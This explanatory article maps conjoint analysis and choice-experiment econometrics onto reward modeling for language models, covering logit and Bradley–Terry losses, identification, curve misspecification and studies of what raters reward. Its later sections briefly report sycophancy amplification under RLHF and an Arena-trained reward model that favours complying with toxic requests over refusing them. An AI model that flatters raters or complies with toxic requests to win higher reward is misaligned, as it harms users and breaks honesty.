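# Conjoint analysis and reward modeling: what choice experiments can reveal about human preference data

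## What is conjoint analysis, and how does a reward model resemble it?

Conjoint analysis is a family of survey methods, most of them from marketing research, for estimating how much people value each feature of a product. Respondents judge whole products or choose between them, and a statistical model infers the value of each feature from their answers. A reward model, which is used to train AI systems such as chatbots, gives a numerical score to an AI response. Developers fit it to similar data, namely people's choices between two or more responses to the same request. The two fields developed separately, but they use the same equation to relate values to choices.

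### A choice between cars

*A Short History of Conjoint Analysis* (Orme, 2010) gives a typical question. A respondent sees three cars and picks one or rejects all three. The first is from the Far East, with rear-wheel drive and four doors, at $16,000. The second is European, with all-wheel drive and two doors, at $20,000. The third is American, with front-wheel drive and four doors, at $18,000.

The attributes here are origin, drive, doors and price, the features on which the options differ. Each value an attribute can take, such as $16,000, is a level. A profile is an option with one level for every attribute, so this question has three profiles. The respondent answers a series of such questions, each with a new mix of levels.

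The analyst estimates part-worths from the answers. A part-worth is the amount that one attribute level adds to an option's utility, or overall value to the person choosing. In an invented example, a buyer's part-worths are 0.5 for the Far East, 0 for rear-wheel drive, 0.6 for four doors and 1.0 for the $16,000 price, so the first car has a utility of 2.1. If the European car has a utility of 1.7 and the American car 1.5, the buyer is most likely to choose the first car, despite preferring any other kind of drive. The method assumes that part-worths simply add up, which Orme lists among its "heroic" assumptions.

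Researchers ask people to choose between whole products, not how much they care about doors, because, according to Orme, people cannot reliably say how they weight separate features but choose between products all the time. Researchers also need to test only a small share of the possible products. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) describes a study of credit cards with 12 attributes, including annual price, cash rebate and access to airport clubs. The attributes had 35 levels in total, which gave 186,624 possible cards. The researchers selected 64 profiles, less than 0.04 percent of the total, so that they could still estimate the separate effect of every level, and each respondent saw only eight. Because all the part-worths are on the same scale, the analyst can add them up for any of the 186,624 cards, including those that no respondent saw and no bank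 has issued.

That last step made the method commercially useful. Analysts put the part-worths into a market simulator, a program that adds up the utility of each competing product for each respondent and predicts who would buy what. A manager can change a fee or drop an insurance benefit in the simulator and see the new predicted market shares.

### From measurement theory to choice experiments

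Conjoint analysis grew out of a 1964 paper by Duncan Luce and John Tukey on what they called conjoint measurement, published in a journal of mathematical psychology. According to Paul Green and colleagues, the aim was to derive numerical scales from rankings. If people rank combinations of two or more factors, and the rankings obey certain axioms, one can measure how much each factor contributes. Green, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, saw that shoppers' rankings of products were data of this kind. He and Vithala Rao introduced the method to marketing in a 1971 article.

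In early studies, a respondent sorted a deck of perhaps eighteen cards, each describing one profile, from best to worst, and researchers estimated that person's part-worths from the order. They soon found that ratings, analyzed with ordinary regression, gave better data than rankings. According to Wharton's business journal, Knowledge at Wharton, Green's first commercial client was Bissell, a maker of spot-cleaning equipment that wanted a new kind of container. A much larger study for Marriott led to the Courtyard hotel chain.

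Conjoint analysis took its use of choices, rather than rankings and ratings, from economics. Daniel McFadden wanted to explain which of several alternatives a person chooses, such as whether a commuter drives or takes the bus. His 1972 working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, published in 1974, set out the model that most of the field still starts from. The model's explanatory variables may include attributes of the alternatives, such as cost, and characteristics of the person, such as income (Rodríguez, *The Conditional Logit Model*). In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden credits earlier work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, so Luce contributed to both traditions.

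In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth combined the two lines of work by keeping the designed profiles of conjoint analysis and analyzing people's choices among them with McFadden's kind of model. Haaijer and Wedel's *Conjoint Choice Experiments* describes the resulting format, in which respondents repeatedly choose one profile from different sets instead of ranking or rating every profile, as they did in older studies. Orme judges the choice format more realistic and easier to defend theoretically, but wasteful, because a respondent reads three full descriptions and reveals only which option they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. Even so, by about 2000 it had overtaken the rating methods in commercial use, helped by off-the-shelf software and better ways of estimating individual part-worths.

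Some researchers object to calling choice experiments a form of conjoint analysis, as Louviere, Flynn and Carson do in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis* (2010). They hold that choice experiments rest on a testable theory of how people decide, while traditional conjoint analysis only splits ratings into parts and has no theory of what the numbers mean. Marketing researchers mostly ignore this objection and say "choice-based conjoint". The distinction still helps to place reward models, which formally resemble choice experiments and use the same theory of how people decide.

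### The random utility model

A buyer who meets the same three cars on two occasions may not choose the same one twice. The random utility model allows for this by splitting the utility of each option into two parts:

U(j) = V(j) + ε(j)

V(j) is the systematic part, which in conjoint analysis is the sum of option j's part-worths. The second term, ε(j), is random noise that covers whatever the researcher does not observe, such as a passing mood or a feature missing from the card. The person chooses the option with the highest U.

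To get probabilities out of this, one has to say how the noise behaves. The usual assumption is that the noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability of choosing option j then takes a simple form, the multinomial logit:

P(j) = exp V(j) / [exp V(1) + exp V(2) + … + exp V(n)]

For the invented buyer above, with utilities of 2.1, 1.7 and 1.5, the formula gives the three cars chances of about 45, 30 and 25 percent (setting aside the option to buy nothing).

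With only two options, A and B, the person picks A whenever ε(B) − ε(A) is smaller than V(A) − V(B). The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution, and so

P(A over B) = exp V(A) / [exp V(A) + exp V(B)] = σ(V(A) − V(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the S-shaped logistic function. Put differently, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference in their utilities. Between the first two cars the gap is 0.4, and the buyer takes the first about 60 percent of the time.

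Adding ten to every utility would not change these probabilities. Analysts therefore cannot infer absolute levels of utility from choices and have to fix a zero point by convention. In conjoint studies, they often set the lowest part-worth within each attribute to zero.

### How developers train a reward model

The language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers. They use human preferences in the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

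A reward model's training data come from comparisons. The language model produces two or more responses to a prompt, and a rater, like the respondent in a conjoint survey, picks the best one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student whose professor has written about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. Most raters would presumably choose the first.

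Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the winning response need not be a good answer, since sometimes every response on offer is wrong. Developers also prefer to compare responses from the model they are training, or a close relative, because different models write in different ways. They often collect more detail than they use. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, and the researchers then reduced each rating to a win or loss. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 2* of an accompanying course that the company dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale. Without it, the data show which option won but not by how much, a limitation Orme also complains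 of in choice-based conjoint.

To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and attach one new layer to the end. The network converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, and the new layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers to produce a single score, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. Training adjusts the whole network until winning responses tend to score above losing ones. It generally makes only one pass through the data, because a second tends to fit the quirks of the particular comparisons.

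The last step trains the language model to raise that score. The model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximizes the average score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. The penalty limits this drift because the score is only a proxy for what people want.

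### Bradley–Terry is a two-option logit

The training rule for the reward model goes back to neither marketing nor economics. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model for paired comparisons in which every item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p(i) / [p(i) + p(j)]. A neural network naturally puts out scores that can be negative, so Lambert substitutes p = exp r. The probability that the rater prefers the chosen response, c, to the rejected one, d, becomes

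exp r(x, c) / [exp r(x, c) + exp r(x, d)] = σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d)).

This is the two-option logit from the previous page of the story, with r in place of V. Zeng and colleagues reach the same line from the other end, by adding Gumbel noise to a rater's utility for each response. To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimizing the average of

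loss = −log σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d)).

This loss is what econometricians call the negative log-likelihood of a binary logit. Suppose the score gap is 0.4, so the model gives the higher-scoring response a 60 percent chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.51 if the rater chose that response and 0.91 if the rater chose the other. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise describes standard pipelines as maximum likelihood under a random utility model.

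Like conjoint utilities, reward model scores have no natural zero point. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to that prompt would not change the loss. Zeng and colleagues note that the data identify a single reward function only after someone fixes the score of a reference response. These comparisons alone therefore do not show that a cooking answer with a score of 3 is better than a legal answer with a score of 2.

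The shared equation links differences in utility to choices, but it doesn't specify how the utility of a response depends on its attributes. A neural network and a sum of part-worths may differ in that respect. The logistic curve can also be replaced. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the random utility structure while letting the data determine the shape of the curve. Both points apply equally to conjoint analysis.

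### Counterparts

| Conjoint analysis | Reward modeling |
|---|---|
| Respondent | Rater |
| Choice question | Prompt with two or more responses |
| Profile | Response |
| Part-worth | Learned weight |
| Total utility of a profile | Score of a response |
| Logit likelihood | Bradley–Terry loss |
| Market simulator | Trained language model |

A part-worth applies to a feature that a person can name, such as four doors. The weights in a reward model's final layer instead apply to the network's internal numbers, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes as a latent embedding of the prompt and response. Individual numbers don't necessarily correspond to qualities such as length or politeness, so to learn how politeness affects a reward model's score, someone has to vary the politeness of responses and measure the change.

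The last row is looser still, although there is more to it than first appears. With the drift penalty in place, the best possible language model, as Zeng and colleagues show, produces each response with a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

That is a multinomial logit again, with the starting model's probabilities as an extra weight. So the trained language model resembles a simulator that assigns market shares to all possible responses, and a smaller β gives the highest-scoring responses a larger share. But a simulator only forecasts how buyers would choose among a given set of products, while training also changes the product. Training is probably closer to the automated search that Orme describes, in which software goes through millions of possible configurations to find the one that scores best on the estimated part-worths.

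Conjoint analysis and reward modeling differ mainly in where the attributes come from and what the estimates are for. In a conjoint study, the researcher lists the attributes in advance and varies them by design, so that price does not rise and fall with the number of doors. A language model's responses come with no such list, and their attributes often change together. The longer of two answers may also be more detailed and more heavily formatted, and we cannot tell from the rater's choice which of these mattered. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, which tries to understand the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, which tries to act in it. Conjoint analysis belongs mostly to the first, because its part-worths are measurements that managers read before making decisions. A reward model belongs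 to the second, because developers optimize a language model hard against its score. As Lambert observes in *Lecture 8*, that score combines helpfulness, tone, format, length and the rater's own tastes into one number.

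## How are choices turned into part-worths?

A choice experiment produces a list of pairs and the option chosen from each. The analyst estimates part-worths from this list using logistic regression, the standard statistical method for explaining outcomes with two possible values. In a small example, one can do most of the calculation by hand.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what raters value in a chatbot's answers to factual questions. The answers vary in three attributes with two levels each: correct or wrong, concise or long, and with or without a list. The raters' part-worths, invented for this example, are 1.6 for correct, 0.5 for concise and −0.3 for list format, with the other level of each attribute set to zero.

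### From pairs to coefficients

The researcher first writes each response as a row of numbers, with a 1 for each of the three named levels it has and a 0 for each it lacks. A correct, long answer with a list becomes (1, 0, 1), and a wrong, concise answer without a list becomes (0, 1, 0). *Preference Measurement*, a textbook chapter on conjoint methods, explains that an attribute with more than two levels needs a column for every level except the baseline. Three tones of voice would therefore need two columns.

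Subtracting the second row from the first gives (1, −1, 1), and anything the two responses share, including the prompt, cancels out. Multiplying each difference by its part-worth and adding the results gives 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, which is the gap between the two utilities, 1.3 and 0.5. In the logit model, this gap is the log-odds that a rater picks the first response, so the probability is σ(0.8), or about 0.69.

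In a real study the researcher doesn't know the part-worths and has to work in the other direction. Let b stand for a guess at them and d for the winner's row minus the loser's row. The guess gives each observed choice a probability of σ(b · d), where b · d means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all comparisons:

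log L(b) = Σ log σ(b · d)

The best estimate is the b that maximizes this sum. If we average the terms instead of adding them and flip the sign, we get the loss that developers minimize when they train a reward model, except that a sum of part-worths replaces the network's score.

With a single attribute the maximum has a formula. Say raters see 100 pairs of answers that differ only in length, and the concise version wins 62 times. Then

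log L(b) = 62 log σ(b) + 38 log σ(−b).

The log-likelihood is −69.3 at b = 0, rises to −66.4 near b = 0.49 and is back at −69.3 by b = 1. Its slope is 62 − 100σ(b), so it peaks where the predicted win rate equals the observed one, at b = log(62/38), or about 0.49. The standard error is about 0.21, so the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.09 to 0.89. A hundred comparisons are enough to show that raters like concise answers, but the strength of that preference remains very uncertain.

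The pairs need not isolate one attribute at a time. These three results would do:

| First response | Second response | Difference (correct, concise, list) | Wins for the first, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long, list | Wrong, concise, no list | (1, −1, 1) | 69 |
| Correct, long, no list | Wrong, concise, no list | (1, −1, 0) | 75 |
| Correct, concise, no list | Correct, long, no list | (0, 1, 0) | 62 |

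The log-odds are 0.80, 1.10 and 0.49. The top two rows differ only in the list, so the list is worth 0.80 − 1.10 = −0.30. Adding the 0.49 for conciseness back to 1.10 gives 1.59 for correctness. Real data contain more kinds of pair than there are part-worths, and the pairs never imply exactly the same values, so software searches for the part-worths that make the observed choices most likely. The search is easy because the log-likelihood has no lower peaks where it could get stuck. It fails when one level wins every time, because 100 wins out of 100 imply log-odds of log(100/0) and the estimate grows without limit.

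Part-worths add up in log-odds, so each one multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. Correctness multiplies the odds by about 5, conciseness by 1.65 and a list by 0.74. The effect in percentage points depends on the starting probability. Between otherwise equal answers, being concise raises the chance of winning from 50 to 62 percent. If the answer is already correct and its rival wrong, the same change raises it only from 83 to 89 percent.

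A reward model is fitted with the same regression, but without the coding step. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes versions in which an item's utility depends on a weighted sum of known features, much as in conjoint analysis. A reward model uses a neural network instead of that sum, so training doesn't produce a readable table of coefficients.

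### Trade-offs and importance

Dividing one part-worth by another gives the rate at which one attribute trades off against the other, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. In the example, correctness is worth 1.6/0.5 = 3.2 times as much as conciseness. Style can't make up for a mistake here, because the best-presented wrong answer has a utility of 0.5 and the worst-presented correct one has 1.3. The 69 percent calculated above is therefore the lowest chance that any correct answer has of being chosen over a wrong one.

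If cost is one of the attributes, the ratio becomes an amount of money. *Genomic testing to determine drug response*, a choice experiment with patients and the public, describes using the ratio to work out willingness to pay. In a simulated example in *Preference Measurement*, ten extra hours of battery life add 1.2 to a product's utility and each dollar of price subtracts 0.15, so the extra hours are worth $8. Raters don't pay for AI responses, but seconds of waiting might be used in place of dollars.

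Analysts also report each attribute's importance, which is its range divided by the sum of all the ranges. An attribute's range is the gap between the part-worths of its best and worst levels. Here the ranges are 1.6, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 2.4, so correctness has an importance of 67 percent, conciseness 21 percent and list format 12.5 percent.

Such figures can differ greatly from what people report when asked directly. *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy* compares the two for seven attributes. In direct ratings, the physicians gave all seven nearly equal weight, between 12.6 and 15.8 percent, with drug efficacy at the top. In their choices, safety for the fetus accounted for 71 percent of the weight and efficacy for less than 6 percent.

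Importance depends on the levels in the study as well as on taste. Suppose the researcher replaces the wrong answers with answers that contain one small slip and have a part-worth of 1.2. The range for correctness shrinks to 0.4, and its importance falls to 33 percent, behind conciseness at 42 percent, even though the raters' tastes haven't changed. Sawtooth Software's *The Basics of Interpreting Conjoint Utilities*, a guide from a maker of conjoint software, gives the example of a buyer for whom price has an importance of 60 percent, which would have been lower with a narrower range of prices. Saying that correctness makes up two thirds of what raters care about therefore means little without a description of how bad the wrong answers were.

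Splitting an attribute into more levels tends to raise its estimated importance, and *Preference Measurement* advises researchers to give attributes equal numbers of levels where they can. Averaging part-worths across respondents can also hide an attribute's importance. If half of all respondents prefer Coke and half prefer Pepsi equally strongly, the two brands have the same average part-worth and brand appears not to matter. Sawtooth Software therefore recommends calculating importance for each person first and then averaging.

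### The missing zero and the missing unit

In conjoint analysis, each attribute has its own zero point of utility, set by convention. One researcher may give long answers a part-worth of 0 and concise ones 0.5, another may use −0.25 and 0.25, and their models will predict the same choices. The first researcher's 0.5 is therefore only the difference in utility between concise and long answers, and doesn't measure how good conciseness is in itself. Orme (2001) warns in *Assessing the Monetary Value of Attribute Levels with Conjoint Analysis* that the absolute sizes of part-worths have no meaning.

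Choices also don't determine the unit of utility. The logit formula assumes that the noise in each option's utility has a fixed variance, π²/6, and the regression measures part-worths relative to that noise. If the raters are tired and the noise in their judgments has twice the standard deviation, the chance that they pick the first response in the original pair is σ(0.8/2), or 60 percent, and the regression returns part-worths of 0.8, 0.25 and −0.15. An analyst who sees only the choices cannot tell whether these raters care half as much or their judgments are twice as noisy.

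Halving every part-worth doesn't change the ratios between them, so correctness is still worth 3.2 times as much as conciseness, and the importances are still 67, 21 and 12.5 percent. Ratios are therefore safer to compare between two studies than raw part-worths. The same is true when comparing individuals, who also differ in how consistently they choose.

Raw scores from different reward models can differ greatly in size. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a measure of occupational bias, calculated from raw scores, that was about 27 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for another model. Because the measure depends on the size of each model's scores, these figures don't show that Eurus-RM-7B is more than ten thousand times as biased.

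The unit matters less when training a chatbot. The best language model under the drift penalty depends on the score divided by β, so doubling both leaves that model unchanged. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* sets a limit on the drift instead of choosing β, so the unit of the reward has no effect.

### Comparing scores across prompts

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary and can differ between prompts, because adding a constant c(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. This does no harm when a language model learns which response to give to a prompt, because c(x) is the same for all responses to that prompt. But developers also use reward models to filter data, scoring a large pool of responses to many prompts and keeping the highest-scoring ones for further training. In that case, c(x) influences which prompts are selected.

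Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much this matters. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six open reward models, they kept the 30 percent of all responses that the model scored highest. These selections had average human ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then had other models write twelve new responses to each prompt, and subtracted the average score of those twelve from the scores of the original four. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but the average human rating fell for all six selections, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

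The raw scores evidently contained useful information about prompts. Even the three models trained on pairwise preferences dropped by 0.15 to 0.33 points, although the pairwise loss does not constrain c(x). Presumably a network that scores every prompt with the same weights learns something about which prompts tend to get good answers. But one can't rely on that. In a second dataset, HelpSteer2, average human ratings were about the same from one prompt to the next, yet 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the six models' scores was between prompts.

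Ratings can supply the zero point that comparisons lack. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models with an extra loss term that pulled the average score for each prompt toward its average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, this improved the selected responses by 0.12 points over a model trained without the term. That model ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better, with 76.1 percent of pairs right against 75.3, so a typical benchmark would have given a higher score to the model that was worse at filtering.

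### When the logistic curve is wrong

A single choice doesn't show how strong a preference is, so the size of a utility gap has to be estimated from how often choices go each way and from the curve that converts win rates into gaps. Reward model training usually relies even more on inference, because the model has to infer strength by generalizing from one comparison to another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from outside the choices, such as how fast a rater answered, since quick answers often go with strong preferences. It compares speeds only within a group, such as one rater's answers. On simulated data, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit while using 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons.

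Without such evidence, the analyst's estimates depend on the assumed curve. Suppose correct answers beat otherwise identical wrong ones 83 percent of the time, and concise answers beat long ones 62 percent of the time. The logistic curve turns these rates into part-worth gaps of 1.6 and 0.5, a ratio of 3.2. If the noise follows a normal distribution instead, the ratio is 3.1. If the chance of winning rises linearly with the gap, it is 2.7.

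A third kind of pair helps to decide between the curves. Under the logistic curve, an answer that is both correct and concise should beat a wrong, wordy one 89 percent of the time. The figure is 90 percent under the normal curve and 95 percent under the straight line. The logistic and normal curves are so close that the choice between them hardly matters here. A result of 95 percent would count against both, but it could also mean that raters value conciseness more when an answer is correct. An analyst who assumes the wrong curve can therefore mistake its poor fit for an interaction between attributes.

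Econometricians have long used single-index models to avoid choosing a curve in advance, and *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* applies the idea to language models. It assumes that the choice between two responses depends on a single number, the difference in their rewards, which is the index:

P(A over B) = Φ(r(A) − r(B))

Φ can be any curve that starts at 0, ends at 1 and never falls. With enough variety in the responses, the choices still determine the reward up to a unit and a zero for each prompt, as they do under the logistic model. A different curve could fit the same choices only if the gaps between rewards were stretched to match. But the gap between A and C has to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and the only stretching that preserves all such sums is multiplication by a constant.

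By the same reasoning, estimating trade-off ratios doesn't strictly require the logistic curve if the gaps vary enough. The running example has too little variation, because three attributes with two levels each allow only thirteen kinds of pair. Adding a continuous attribute, such as the number of words, would help.

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) shows how to estimate the curve. With the scores held fixed, an algorithm sorts the comparisons by predicted gap. Where a larger gap went with fewer wins, it merges the neighboring comparisons and gives them their average win rate, repeating until the curve never falls. One method in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* alternates this step with improving the language model.

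Simulations in the same paper showed that assuming the wrong curve can hurt performance. They compared methods that estimate the curve with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that assumes the logistic curve and trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The true curve was a blend of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions, as if a hidden feature randomly favored one response or the other. Without a shift, all the methods did well. As the shift grew, DPO got steadily worse, while the best of the methods that estimate the curve stayed ahead throughout. A small test with a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, showed a similar pattern. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) found significant losses for most of the algorithms it compared when they assumed a logistic curve and the true one was a straight line. In all these tests a formula generated the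 preferences, so it is still unclear how much human raters' departures from the logistic curve hurt results in practice.

Some preferences don't fit any curve. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses in which B beats D 98 percent of the time, D beats C 94 percent, and C beats B 64 percent. The paper presents this as a pattern that the logistic curve cannot produce, but Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, as these do. A developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to such data and get a score for every response. In this case, the average log-odds favor A and B over C and D, but the fitted scores for A and B are lower on average than those for C and D.

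## Which features of AI responses do raters and reward models favor?

Several research groups have fitted this kind of regression to real comparisons of AI responses. Few call their coefficients part-worths, though they serve the same purpose. Nobody chose which features each response would have, so the researchers count or label features afterwards and have trouble separating the effects of those that occur together.

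### Style in Arena votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. Its leaderboard comes from a Bradley–Terry model that gives each language model a single strength. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the research group behind the site, introduced an extension called style control. The group added four features of the answers to the regression: their length, and the number of lists, headers and bold passages. The log-odds that A beats B become

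strength(A) − strength(B) + γ(1)·z(1) + … + γ(4)·z(4)

Each z is the relative difference between the two answers on one feature, (A − B)/(A + B), rescaled to make the coefficients γ comparable. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-word gap in length large when the answers have 40 and 20 words, and almost zero when they have 520 and 500.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
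| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means that one extra rescaled unit of length multiplies a response's odds of winning by 1.28, which raises a 50 percent chance to 56 percent. The coefficient for lists more than triples when length is left out of the regression. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient then includes part of the effect of length.

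When LMSYS controlled for style on its leaderboard, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational. A step-by-step answer is longer and probably also better, in which case controlling for length removes some credit for quality as well as for style.

Arena later added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, as labeled by a Gemini model. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, though only 54 percent of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to make fun of them and prefer answers that do.

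Arena's latest controls are for factors outside the text. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began to count votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns, and Arena added a term for each effect. It has also found that style has different effects when models search the web, and in August 2025 it made plain Bradley–Terry the default for its search leaderboard. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for loading time, the closest equivalent to a price in this kind of data.

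### From chosen features to discovered ones

Measuring a quality such as factuality, unlike counting words or headers, requires a judge. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to score each response on 13 qualities. A logistic regression on the differences between paired responses' scores then gave each quality a weight, producing a reward model with a readable table of coefficients. On HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the largest coefficients were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for enough detail and 0.187 for factuality. When a smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, did the scoring, attention to context had the largest coefficient, 0.420, so the weights depend partly on which model does the scoring.

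When Go and colleagues used this simple model to pick the best of 16 responses, another language model, Claude 2, preferred the pick to a randomly chosen response 74 percent of the time. The figure was 59 percent for an ordinary reward model built on the same Flan-T5-XL.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) learned the features from the data, because a list drawn up in advance can't reveal a preference that nobody thought of. They converted each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from a few recurring patterns. The network had 32 patterns available and used about four per pair.

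The patterns are only numbers at this point. To name each one, a language model described how the two responses differed in five pairs where the pattern was strong, for example that one used emojis. A second language model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped any pattern whose description didn't match its values. They then ran a logistic regression of the raters' choices on each remaining feature, controlling for the difference in word count, and reported each effect as a change in the predicted win rate.

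They did this separately for seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding. The results therefore reveal little about how much raters value correctness. The table gives some of the effects in percentage points. PRISM is a set of conversations, many on values or controversial topics, with people from dozens of countries. In Community Alignment, one language model wrote several responses meant to reflect different values.

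| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 |
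| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

The features accounted for much of what is predictable in the choices, achieving on average 67 percent of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. They also resembled the reasons raters gave. Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and 60 percent of these explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair of responses being compared, versus 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.

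Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting did well across the datasets, but most preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same features in 10,000 response pairs from each dataset. Jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena users strongly favored an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it. The datasets differ in their raters, prompts and responses, so one can't tell whether the raters have different tastes or whether anyone would want fewer jokes in a conversation about, for example, abortion.

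Even a large effect can be misinterpreted if one reads only its label. Sustainability scored −34 points in Community Alignment, apparently because raters disliked irrelevant mentions of it rather than environmentalism in general. When the researchers read the examples, they found responses that brought up sustainability where it had no bearing on the question, and three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even for users who ask about it.

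The penalty for refusals on Arena is more worrying. In comparisons where this feature was strong, one response had rightly refused a toxic request, the other had often complied, and most raters chose the one that complied. On a safety test where guessing would score 25 percent, a reward model trained on Arena data picked the right response only 8.9 percent of the time. After the researchers swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 comparisons with the strongest refusal feature, the score rose to 46.2 percent, and performance on other tests stayed about the same. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause raters' choices. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists a service, launched in July 2026, that uses reward models based on its users' preferences to rank language models.

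### What raters say they want

Before rating any responses, participants in PRISM scored how important various attributes of an AI response were to them, from 0 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares these stated priorities with the weights implied by the same people's ratings. The sample contains 1,396 raters and 29,347 responses that 21 language models wrote in late 2023. In each conversation, up to four models answered the rater's opening message, and the rater scored each answer from 1 to 100.

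Because these are ratings, the researchers could use ordinary linear regression. They compared responses only within a conversation, which holds the rater and the prompt constant, and controlled for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen. They measured twelve text features. Seven were meant to capture attributes from the survey. For example, they used the density of numbers and names to measure factuality, and the count of cautionary phrases to measure safety. The survey hadn't covered the other five, which included length, formatting and refusals.

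Length had the largest effect. A response one standard deviation longer than the others received 5.56 more points. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points, lists and headings 1.93, and coherence 1.58. Refusals and disclaimers lowered scores by 2.14 points, and cautionary phrases made no measurable difference. These effects are modest, since scores within a typical conversation spanned 52 points. The model and screen position alone explained 19.5 percent of the variance, and adding all twelve features raised that to 25.6 percent.

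The researchers then tested whether people who called an attribute important also gave it more weight. At first they found no clear link. A one-standard-deviation increase in stated importance went with a rise of only 0.09 points in the weight on the matching text feature, which is within the margin of error. But most of the text features turned out to be poor measures of what raters perceived. Raters hardly saw responses dense with numbers and names as more factual, for example. The weak link therefore doesn't show that people don't know what they want.

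Chen and colleagues therefore used other raters' judgments of the model behind the response instead. This time, one standard deviation more stated importance went with a rise of 0.93 points. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the attributes, for example by pairing stated concern for safety with perceived creativity, the figure dropped to about zero. So people who said they cared about factuality did favor the models that others found factual. A choice experiment largely avoids this measurement problem by stating the attribute levels, so poor measurement is unlikely to explain the gap between the physicians' ratings and their choices in the earlier example.

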